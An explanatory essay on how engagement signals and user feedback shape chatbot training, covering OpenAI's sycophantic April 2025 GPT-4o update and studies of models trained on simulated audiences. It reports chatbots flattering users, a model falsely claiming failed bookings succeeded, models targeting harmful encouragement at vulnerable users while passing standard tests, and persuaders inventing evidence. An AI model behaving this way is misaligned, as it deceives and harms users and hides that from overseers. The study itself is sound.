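Suppose a user writes at midnight that they should go to bed because they have an interview at nine. A chatbot could wish them a lovely night and send its love, say it has been meaning to share a secret, or remind them to set an alarm. The secret would score highest on Chai's continuation label, since the user will probably write back to ask about it, while the warm farewell would score highest on Meta's heart model. The reminder may be the most useful reply, but it would not score well on either.

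A team can thus raise one kind of engagement while lowering another. Meta's heart-trained assistant asked fewer questions and closed more conversations, which could easily have shortened them, though Han and colleagues don't report conversation length. At Chai, the reward model that did best on conversation length was not the one that did best on retention. When a company says that an update increased engagement, it matters which behavior the company counted and over what period.

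The signals overlap. An incoherent reply would probably make the user leave, prompt a retry and get no heart, so any of the three can help a weak chatbot improve. They are more likely to diverge once replies are good enough to differ mainly in how a conversation feels or when it ends.

### What Meta did with its character chatbots

Another Meta team tried both kinds of signal on the chatbots that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which play characters much as Chai's do. *CharacterFlywheel* describes predictors for several user reactions, including replying within ten minutes and leaving a heart. The team found these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards. It kept only the ones for replies and thumbs-up, and used them to help choose training examples.

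Some of the reasons match what happened with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs-up after a final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the predictor favored long answers over questions. The researchers connect this habit of giving a thumbs-up at the end of conversations to the flattery OpenAI found in ChatGPT, which the next section covers. Positive reactions were also much more common in some kinds of chat, so a predictor could do well by spotting a romantic role-play without assessing the reply.

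The team's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. In a small study, the predictors for writing back and for a thumbs-up mostly ranked versions of the chatbot the same way the annotators did. This is limited support for behavioral signals, because the annotators were judging engagement too.

Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased both how often people used the chatbots and how much they used them, by up to 8.8 and 19.4 percent respectively. The exception was version 12, which reduced the amount of use by 2.9 percent in the live test. Emoji use had also jumped. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, compared with the usual 50 to 65 percent, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the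 time. Human comparisons did not prevent the problem, but the second reward model and the live test helped reveal it. The team now treats any rate above 65 percent as a warning of overoptimization.

The annotators' judgments also went out of date quickly. On comparisons from live chats with the characters, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply 61 percent of the time in the September batch. In the October, November and December batches, it was right 50 to 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. The annotators supplied new comparisons every month or so, and each retrained model was right on 63 to 67 percent of the newest batch.

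## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Before launch, some of the people who checked ChatGPT's behavior for OpenAI had concerns about an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model. The company released the update anyway because users in a live test seemed to like it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

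### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that are correct, helpful, and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior.

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

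An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.2 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.4 points higher on each of two new signals. If engineers add one new signal with 20 percent of the weight, the frank reply still wins by 0.08 points. If they add both, at 20 percent each, the flattering reply wins by 0.04. The real update was more complicated because it also involved memory and fresh data, which are not rewards. OpenAI has not published the signals' weights or explained what the primary signal consists of.

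OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy and that user feedback had likely amplified it. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have made the cause clearer, but OpenAI reported no such experiment.

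### The test results and the objection

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage.

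This A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well in the test whether its replies have become more useful or only more flattering.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. A version called HH internally won the A/B test. It then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check".

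| | OpenAI | Employees, in Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return daily |
| Objection | Some expert testers felt the behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about tone and style | HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users with over-the-top language |
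| Was sycophancy named? | Not explicitly in hands-on testing | Model Behavior set up a Slack channel to discuss it |

The last row matters most because, if the employees are right, OpenAI overruled people who had correctly identified the problem, not just testers who felt vaguely uneasy. Both accounts may be true, since a Slack discussion is not necessarily part of formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time.

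OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's explanation, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be overruling the testers' vibe checks on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

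The decision was easier to defend at the time. A small team's taste is weak evidence against the preferences of a much larger group, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had disliked updates that turned out well. But the A/B test measured whether users liked HH, which nobody disputed. Model Behavior objected to the reason they liked it, and testing ten times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely without settling that objection.

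### Why the public reacted differently

Complaints began as soon as HH reached all users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

The A/B test may still have measured the average user's reaction correctly, because the people who complained were the most vocal ones. Users may also tire of flattery. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

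Another possible reason, though only a guess, is that praise is hard to judge from a single conversation. Someone who hears that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see that other people got the same praise. People in a small A/B test rarely get to compare replies, but after a public launch they can post them online, which could lead them to ridicule replies they would have given a thumbs-up in private.

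### The version OpenAI went back to

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was one of the versions chief executive Sam Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company didn't want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

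If GG was already sycophantic, a thumbs reward introduced in April can't be the whole explanation. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), reports that OpenAI had relied on user feedback for longer. People involved in training told the newspaper that GPT-4o had learned from millions of daily comparisons in which ChatGPT users picked the better of two replies. OpenAI called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

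Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

In these comparisons, people directly judge whole replies, much as the paid raters did when they ranked InstructGPT's answers. So a reward based on people's deliberate choices can still favor flattery if those people are the ones being flattered.

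GG stayed in use while reports of harm accumulated. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI and some others say it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises and how many of these people would have become ill anyway. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), at least eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia.

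### Thumbs and return visits

Users give a thumbs-up deliberately, but it rates a single reply and reflects how they felt when they read it. Return visits are a record of behavior and don't show whether people came back for help, out of habit or from attachment.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came for. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

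Earlier research gave some reason to doubt that return visits measure benefit to users. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month, and those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. But a return-visit metric would count the heaviest users among the product's biggest successes.

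The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025.

Return rates are also a poor way to detect rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test of 100,000. If an update doubled that number, the extra cases could change the return rate by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the rate would rise if those people became absorbed in the chatbot.

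### Training on a signal and selecting with it

The reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changed the model during training. Training can create a habit that no engineer planned, because it rewards many small changes in the same direction. Return visits, as far as the published accounts show, influenced only which finished version OpenAI released. Choosing a version by A/B test doesn't make any version more sycophantic, but it can lead to the release of the most sycophantic one, and the next update may start from that version.

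Selection alone can therefore push a chatbot towards retention. It is easier to make a model agree with people or end every reply with a question than to make it right more often, so candidate versions may differ more in clinginess than in helpfulness. If the two qualities vary independently, a one-point increase in either brings back the same number of users, and clinginess has twice the standard deviation of helpfulness, then the version with the highest return rate will, on average, gain four times as much in clinginess as in helpfulness.

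Helpfulness still rises in this example. It would fall only if clingier versions tended to be less helpful, with a correlation below −0.5. That could happen if a model keeps people happy by not correcting their mistakes. But a company that selects for return visits may well get a chatbot that is both more helpful and harder to leave.

HH fits this argument fairly well, since users came back to it more often and the Model Behavior team thought it was too eager to keep talking. Thumb ratings are a less obvious source of that eagerness, because Meta's assistant, which was trained on heart reactions, asked fewer questions and said goodbye too soon. But HH was chosen from a handful of candidates, and the published accounts don't describe how the others behaved. If they were all equally sycophantic, the A/B test made no difference to how sycophantic the released model was. Users also preferred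 HH's replies, so it might have won even without its higher return rate.

GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, is mild evidence against the argument. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the model avoids unnecessary follow-up questions when users casually ask for advice. A company that selected only for longer conversations would probably have kept those questions, but one that selected for return visits might drop them, because people may prefer to come back to a less tiresome assistant.

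### A sycophancy score and a growth target

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to give its expert testers more influence. It said it would block releases over behavior or personality problems, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, publish more about each update, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

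GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test of these promises. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the main model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

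This is a large improvement, and it shows that A/B tests can measure sycophancy when a company looks for it. But the score is also a proxy, so training against it could leave subtler flattery that the scoring method misses. The card doesn't say whether people or an AI model assigned the scores.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in October he promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. These users had explicitly asked for GPT-4o, so their preference can't be dismissed as a passing impulse. But according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1 percent of users still used GPT-4o daily before OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

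Growth remained a priority. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal honestly by improving the product, but such a goal also makes a version like HH more attractive to the people choosing which version to release.

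Schechner and colleagues report that in December, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review. Yet executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay that month's model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. The employees' request, as reported, was not about sycophancy, but its refusal suggests that staff still had limited power to stop a launch.

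### The 2026 safety reports

OpenAI now publishes test results alongside new default models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long simulated conversations. *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) does the same and adds tests for teenagers. Neither lists a sycophancy score among its safety evaluations, although OpenAI may measure it internally. Emotional reliance is related to sycophancy but is not the same thing, since a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without making the user emotionally dependent.

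OpenAI has taken its promise to block launches over behavior furthest in addressing a different risk. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before OpenAI employees can use it widely. The company introduced these tests along with security controls for a model that can act autonomously and find serious software flaws.

Like the April 2025 update, the August release went ahead despite signs of a problem in testing. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of messages from the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7 percent for the model it replaced. The violation rate had tripled, though it was still lower than for the default models of early 2026. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments and released the model.

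The live experiment measured harmful replies, not only whether users were pleased, which makes it much better evidence than the A/B test of HH. But the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and such conversations are rare in ordinary use, so a live experiment would have to be very large to detect the same change. OpenAI doesn't give the experiment's size. The company said it would investigate the discrepancy after launch.

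## Experiments with simulated audiences and users

Isolating the effect of a single reward, such as ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, requires a controlled experiment. Such experiments are expensive to run on live users, and it would be unethical to train a chatbot on vulnerable people to see whether it learns to exploit them. Some researchers therefore use AI models to play customers, voters or chatbot users. A simulated audience can rate thousands of texts at little cost, and researchers can compare a generator's writing before and after training while keeping everything else the same. The results apply to people only if the simulated audience reacts as people would.

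### Two drafts and twenty personas

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The title refers to Moloch, a biblical god associated with child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the title to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that leaves everyone worse off.

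The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to write persuasive text that stayed faithful to the source. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For every training item, the generator wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 personas. Each persona commented on both versions and chose one. The personas came from a collection of short character biographies. The two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

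El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the version that most personas preferred, along with the reasoning the generator had written before it, and trained the generator to reproduce both. They discarded the loser. Text feedback adds a second exercise, in which the generator also learns to predict what each persona said about the two versions. Training then minimizes

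−log P(winning version) − λ × (sum of log P(comment) over the 20 personas)

where λ, set to 1, is the weight on the comments. The second term doesn't directly reward persuasive writing. El and Zou hoped that a generator able to anticipate a customer's objections would write better pitches, and text feedback did do slightly better on average in all three tasks.

To measure harm, they gave each text and its source to the larger GPT-4o with a yes-or-no question, which they call a probe. The table shows the share of texts flagged before and after training, with the relative change in brackets.

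| | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.43% (+57%) | 0.91% → 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% → 2.41% (+6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 30.01% (+12%) | 26.69% → 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% → 24.45% (+6%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 6.97% (+22%) | 5.70% → 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26%) |
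| Posts: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% → 1.69% (+6%) | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% → 1.24% (+27%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+40%) |
| Posts: disinformation | 1.66% → 3.97% (+139%) | 1.66% → 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% → 6.64% (−15%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−29%) |

The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama's posts, which contained less disinformation after training but still more than Qwen's.

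El and Zou warn of a "race to the bottom", in which each company has to match its rivals' dishonesty. Their experiment covers only the first step, because each model trained once on choices between its own drafts and no competitor then adapted to the result.

### The figures in the abstract

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but in the paper's tables these figures come from different training methods. The paired election figures come from different methods and different models. The table puts each gain beside the change in harm for the same model and method.

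| | Win rate above 50% | Relative change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: Llama, rejection fine-tuning | **+6.3 points** | misrepresentation +5.7% |
| Sales: Llama, text feedback | +5.9 points | misrepresentation **+14.0%** |
| Elections: Llama, text feedback | **+4.9 points** | disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
| Elections: Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 points | disinformation **+22.3%**, populism **+12.5%** |
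| Posts: Qwen, text feedback | **+7.5 points** | disinformation **+188.6%**, unsafe encouragement **+16.3%** |

The figures in bold appear in the abstract. Only the social media figures for gain and harm come from the same model and training method. Pairing the sales figures correctly would make little difference, since text feedback gave almost the same gain, but the elections claim combines Llama's gain with Qwen's harm.

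The "increase in sales" is also a difference in percentage points, not a percentage increase. Trained Llama had a win rate of 56.3 percent, 6.3 points above the 50 percent that would mean a tie with the untrained model. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products on offer, so the experiment couldn't test whether better pitches would raise total sales.

The average for disinformation in posts is misleading for another reason. El and Zou report a rise of 71.1 percent, the mean of the four relative changes in the bottom row of the first table. Qwen's changes dominate this mean because its starting rate was low. Averaging the underlying rates instead gives an increase from 4.7 to 5.2 percent of posts, or about 11 percent.

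### Nine misleading pitches, then fifteen

A Language Log reader mocked the "spurious precision" of a figure like 188.6 percent, and the underlying counts support the complaint. Qwen's 0.91 percent is about nine sales pitches out of 1,024, and its 1.43 percent is about 15. Two batches from an unchanged model would differ by at least this much roughly one time in three. The number of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49, an increase far too large to be due to chance.

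El and Zou ran each probe three times and reported how much the results varied. That variation shows how consistent GPT-4o's answers were, but not how much the rates would change if the generator wrote a new batch of texts or were retrained.

A second experiment gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance. El and Zou repeated everything with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence. The untrained models' results changed too, although the audience can't have influenced them. Untrained Qwen's disinformation rate in posts was 1.66 percent in the first experiment and 2.70 percent in the second, an increase of 63 percent. Untrained Llama's rate fell from 7.78 percent to 5.86 percent, a drop of 25 percent. Training with text feedback had appeared to reduce Llama's rate by 29 percent, so that improvement may be mostly noise.

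With this second audience, the trained models won by similar or larger margins, but harm rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Populist language and misrepresentation increased for both models under both methods. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. El and Zou conclude that the effect depends on the type of harm and the audience. They suggest that exaggerated marketing and populist language appeal to almost anyone, while other tactics may work only on personas with a life story and a worldview.

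### What the probes count

Both disinformation probes check whether the text contains numbers or statistics that are missing from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. Added figures are easy to check for, but a post that blamed the wrong group for the bombing would pass if it added none. The probes would also count a correct figure as disinformation if the model added it from general knowledge.

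The misrepresentation probe uses language from US consumer protection law. It tests whether the pitch recommends, justifies or minimizes conduct that would probably be unfair or deceptive. Read literally, this is different from testing whether the pitch describes the product correctly. El and Zou's example of misrepresentation is a pitch that calls a watch case "silicone" when the product description doesn't mention silicone. A judge could easily fail to flag such a claim, which may be one reason the rates are so low.

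Populist language is the most debatable of the five measures. The probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which a candidate can use sincerely. El and Zou count them as harmful because they oversimplify issues and divide people, and because the model uses them only to win approval.

People checked 20 texts for each probe. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 for each of four probes and on 16 for unsafe encouragement, where GPT-4o missed four of the ten texts they considered harmful. These samples are too small to show whether the probes make the same mistakes before and after training. For instance, if training makes every pitch sound more excited, GPT-4o might flag more of them even if they contain no more false claims.

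### What human shoppers preferred

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback. The 38 participants who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9 percent of the time.

This is a close match, but the human figure is less certain than it looks. El and Zou's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but about 19 people judged each pair of pitches, and people often prefer the same pitch. If choices about the same product had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would more than double and the result could be due to chance. The comparison also covers only one model, one method and one task, and nobody tested the campaign statements or news posts on people.

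The participants did not judge whether the pitches were honest. Their choices show that the trained model had become more persuasive, but dishonesty can explain only a little of the gain. The probe flagged 2.6 percent of trained Llama's pitches. Even if those pitches had won all their contests instead of half, they would have added only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. The same calculation for Qwen's posts gives at most 2.4 points out of 7.5. Most of the improvement must come from features that the probes don't detect, such as livelier wording or exaggeration too mild to flag. If the probes caught the seriously dishonest texts, a company could therefore discard what they flagged and keep most of the benefit.

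### How well AI models imitate people

The match on sales pitches is encouraging, but broader tests have gone less well. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict how that person would respond in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answers and the model's was 0.20. A straight-line prediction with that correlation accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

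The full profiles were barely more accurate than profiles with only 14 demographic facts. On a scale where 1 means perfect accuracy, they scored 0.748 and 0.746 respectively, while random answers scored 0.629. The simulated people's average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were stereotyped, too similar to one another and too rational. An audience that is too rational might see through a sales trick that works on people, or respond to a list of specifications that people would skip.

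El and Zou only needed to predict which text would win, not how individuals would respond. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) similarly argues that simulated people can be useful for comparing methods even if they differ from the real population, as New Yorkers differ from people in Jakarta. The paper also says it is still largely unknown whether they can reliably replace an A/B test.

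A simulated audience can match the real average and still be wrong about every group. Suppose 60 percent of real women and 40 percent of real men prefer an advertisement, and the simulated audience has the two figures reversed. With equal numbers of women and men, both audiences average 50 percent. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) collects real cases of this kind. In one, from Argyle and co-authors (2023), the overall correlation between simulated and human voting patterns in America was at least 0.90, but for political independents it was about 0.02.

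Tigre and Souto separate two sources of error in simulated audiences. The audience may contain the wrong mix of people, which a company can often correct by giving some groups more weight. The simulated members of a group may also respond differently from its real members, in which case the company needs answers from real people. Tigre and Souto cite work by Krsteski and co-authors in which a correction for the whole population increased the error for women by 58.5 percent.

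A simulated audience may also prefer writing in a style like its own, as many AI judges do, and El and Zou acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini could have this bias. They argue that it would matter less if people had AI assistants shop for them, because the real audience would then be an AI. Buyers would still care whether claims about a product were true, such as whether the watch case was silicone.

### Persuasion and accuracy with 77,000 people

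For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults rather than simulated audiences. Language models tried to change people's minds about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, they used it to pick the reply with the largest predicted shift from at least 12 candidates (best-of-N selection). For two open Llama models, this increased the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The trade-off El and Zou describe therefore also appears with real people, though it is modest.

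Hackenburg and colleagues got a different result with a second method, training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, much as rejection fine-tuning trains models to imitate winning pitches. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, while persuasiveness didn't change significantly. The conversations came from many models, including some far larger than the smaller Llama, so that model may have learned better information from them. In El and Zou's experiment, each model could learn only from its own drafts.

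False claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion more than its cause. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims, accurate or not. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a conversation contained an estimated 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate, or about one false claim.

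### Two users in a hundred

All these experiments rewarded a model for its effect on an audience as a whole. A chatbot can also adapt to each user, and if it has information about its users, it can learn to mislead only those who reward it for doing so.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, published before ChatGPT's sycophantic update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on approval ratings from simulated users in four settings. In one, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking system failed. Users couldn't see the error themselves and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Some approved of replies that encouraged the habit, and the chatbot learned to give those replies.

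The researchers then made most of the users in the second setting sensible. They described a small group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only that group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these users were 2 percent of the total, the trained model encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when it wasn't told outright that these users were gullible.

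A simple calculation shows why training leads there. Suppose 1,000 users rate each reply +1 or −1, and 980 of them approve only of honest advice while the other 20 approve only of encouragement.

| The chatbot | Rating from the 980 | Rating from the 20 | Average rating | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | +1 | −1 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Encourages everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 | 100% |
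| Encourages only the 20 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 | 2% |

The majority's ratings protect only the majority, because the chatbot can please both groups by treating them differently. From the first row to the third, the company sees its average rating improve slightly, while the share of harmful replies to the other 20 goes from none to all.

Inspecting conversations can also easily miss the change. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36 percent chance of including none of the 20 users. If the vulnerable group were only 0.07 percent of users, OpenAI's estimate for psychosis or mania, even a sample of 1,000 would miss it about half the time. And if the chatbot reacts to cues in a user's background, a standard test without those cues won't reveal the behavior, however many questions it contains. Williams and colleagues found that their models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity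 hardly changed, and the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original.

Measuring harm separately for vulnerable users would expose the problem, but a company must first identify them. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which contain cues about who is vulnerable. Adding safety training or using AI judges to filter the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

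The researchers told the AI playing the vulnerable users what to approve of, and they concede that one of the four settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. It does show that a model can find such people if they exist, and Williams and colleagues argue that the 2 percent result makes the exact number less important.

### Whether larger models are safer

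*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of the four settings, made half the users vulnerable, and trained 11 models of different sizes. It measured how much more harmful each model's replies to vulnerable users were than its replies to the others.

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less than smaller ones did when the chatbot played a therapist (correlation with size −0.84), but more when a general-purpose chatbot gave advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. The harmful effect of size disappeared when they told the chatbot it was a therapist. Larger models became less exploitative than smaller ones only after the researchers also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in how the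 two groups of users wrote. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit warning but are also better at detecting when a user is seeking approval.

Models' behavior before training predicted poorly how harmful they would be afterward. Three of the Qwen models treated both groups alike at the start of the therapy setting, but one of them ended up more exploitative than much smaller models. Of seven standard safety tests, only one for sycophancy strongly predicted harm, and only in the advice setting.

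The training method may also matter. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, the original experiment collected 160 conversations in each round and trained on the ten with the highest ratings and the ten with the lowest. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, about three of the 160 conversations involve a vulnerable user. If all three get top ratings, they make up almost a third of the positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same user, so training could reinforce harmful replies only if the model already wrote them fairly often. Safety training makes such replies rare, and two models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models.

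The simulated users are the weakest part of this experiment. Three people rated 150 replies for harm, and the AI judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another. But the researchers also had a second AI model predict user satisfaction, and its ratings agreed poorly with those used in training. The models might therefore have learned different behavior if they had been trained with a different simulated user.

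### Penalties for invented evidence

OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on election messages, but it accepted the sales and social media tasks. Such a ban does little to help a company that wants its sales text to be both persuasive and honest.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, looked for ways to make a model both persuasive and honest. They used records of criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. After each of three arguments, the juror reported how likely a conviction was. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so anything the prosecutor added was invented. Such inventions are easier to identify than misleading claims in a sales pitch.

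When the reward depended only on the juror's change of mind, the prosecutor became much more persuasive. With a juror who started at 10 percent, the average shift rose from 37 or 49 percentage points, depending on the model, to 86. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. These effects are much larger than those El and Zou found, perhaps because the prosecutor went through 100 steps of reinforcement learning against a stubborn juror, while their models trained once on the better of two drafts.

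False evidence and logical argument were both among the tactics most closely associated with changing the juror's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found no such advantage for made-up information in persuading people. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but if an AI juror is easier to fool than a person, a generator trained to persuade it would learn to lie more than one trained on real audiences.

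Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Explaining which tactics were unacceptable, and training on honest examples first, reduced the problem at the start. The effect faded as reinforcement learning continued.
- Teaching the prosecutor to recognize invented evidence made it almost perfect at the task, but it used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.
- Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable tactic, in addition to explaining the rules, reduced the number of such tactics by 55 to 72 percent. The prosecutor still became more persuasive, but by much less than without the penalty.

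A penalty of 0.3 is large when the juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9. It outweighs the benefit of any false claim that shifts the juror by less than 30 percentage points. But it applies only once per type, so after the first invented claim, further ones add no penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty worked better against coercive tactics, such as pressing the juror to change their mind, than against false and distorted claims.

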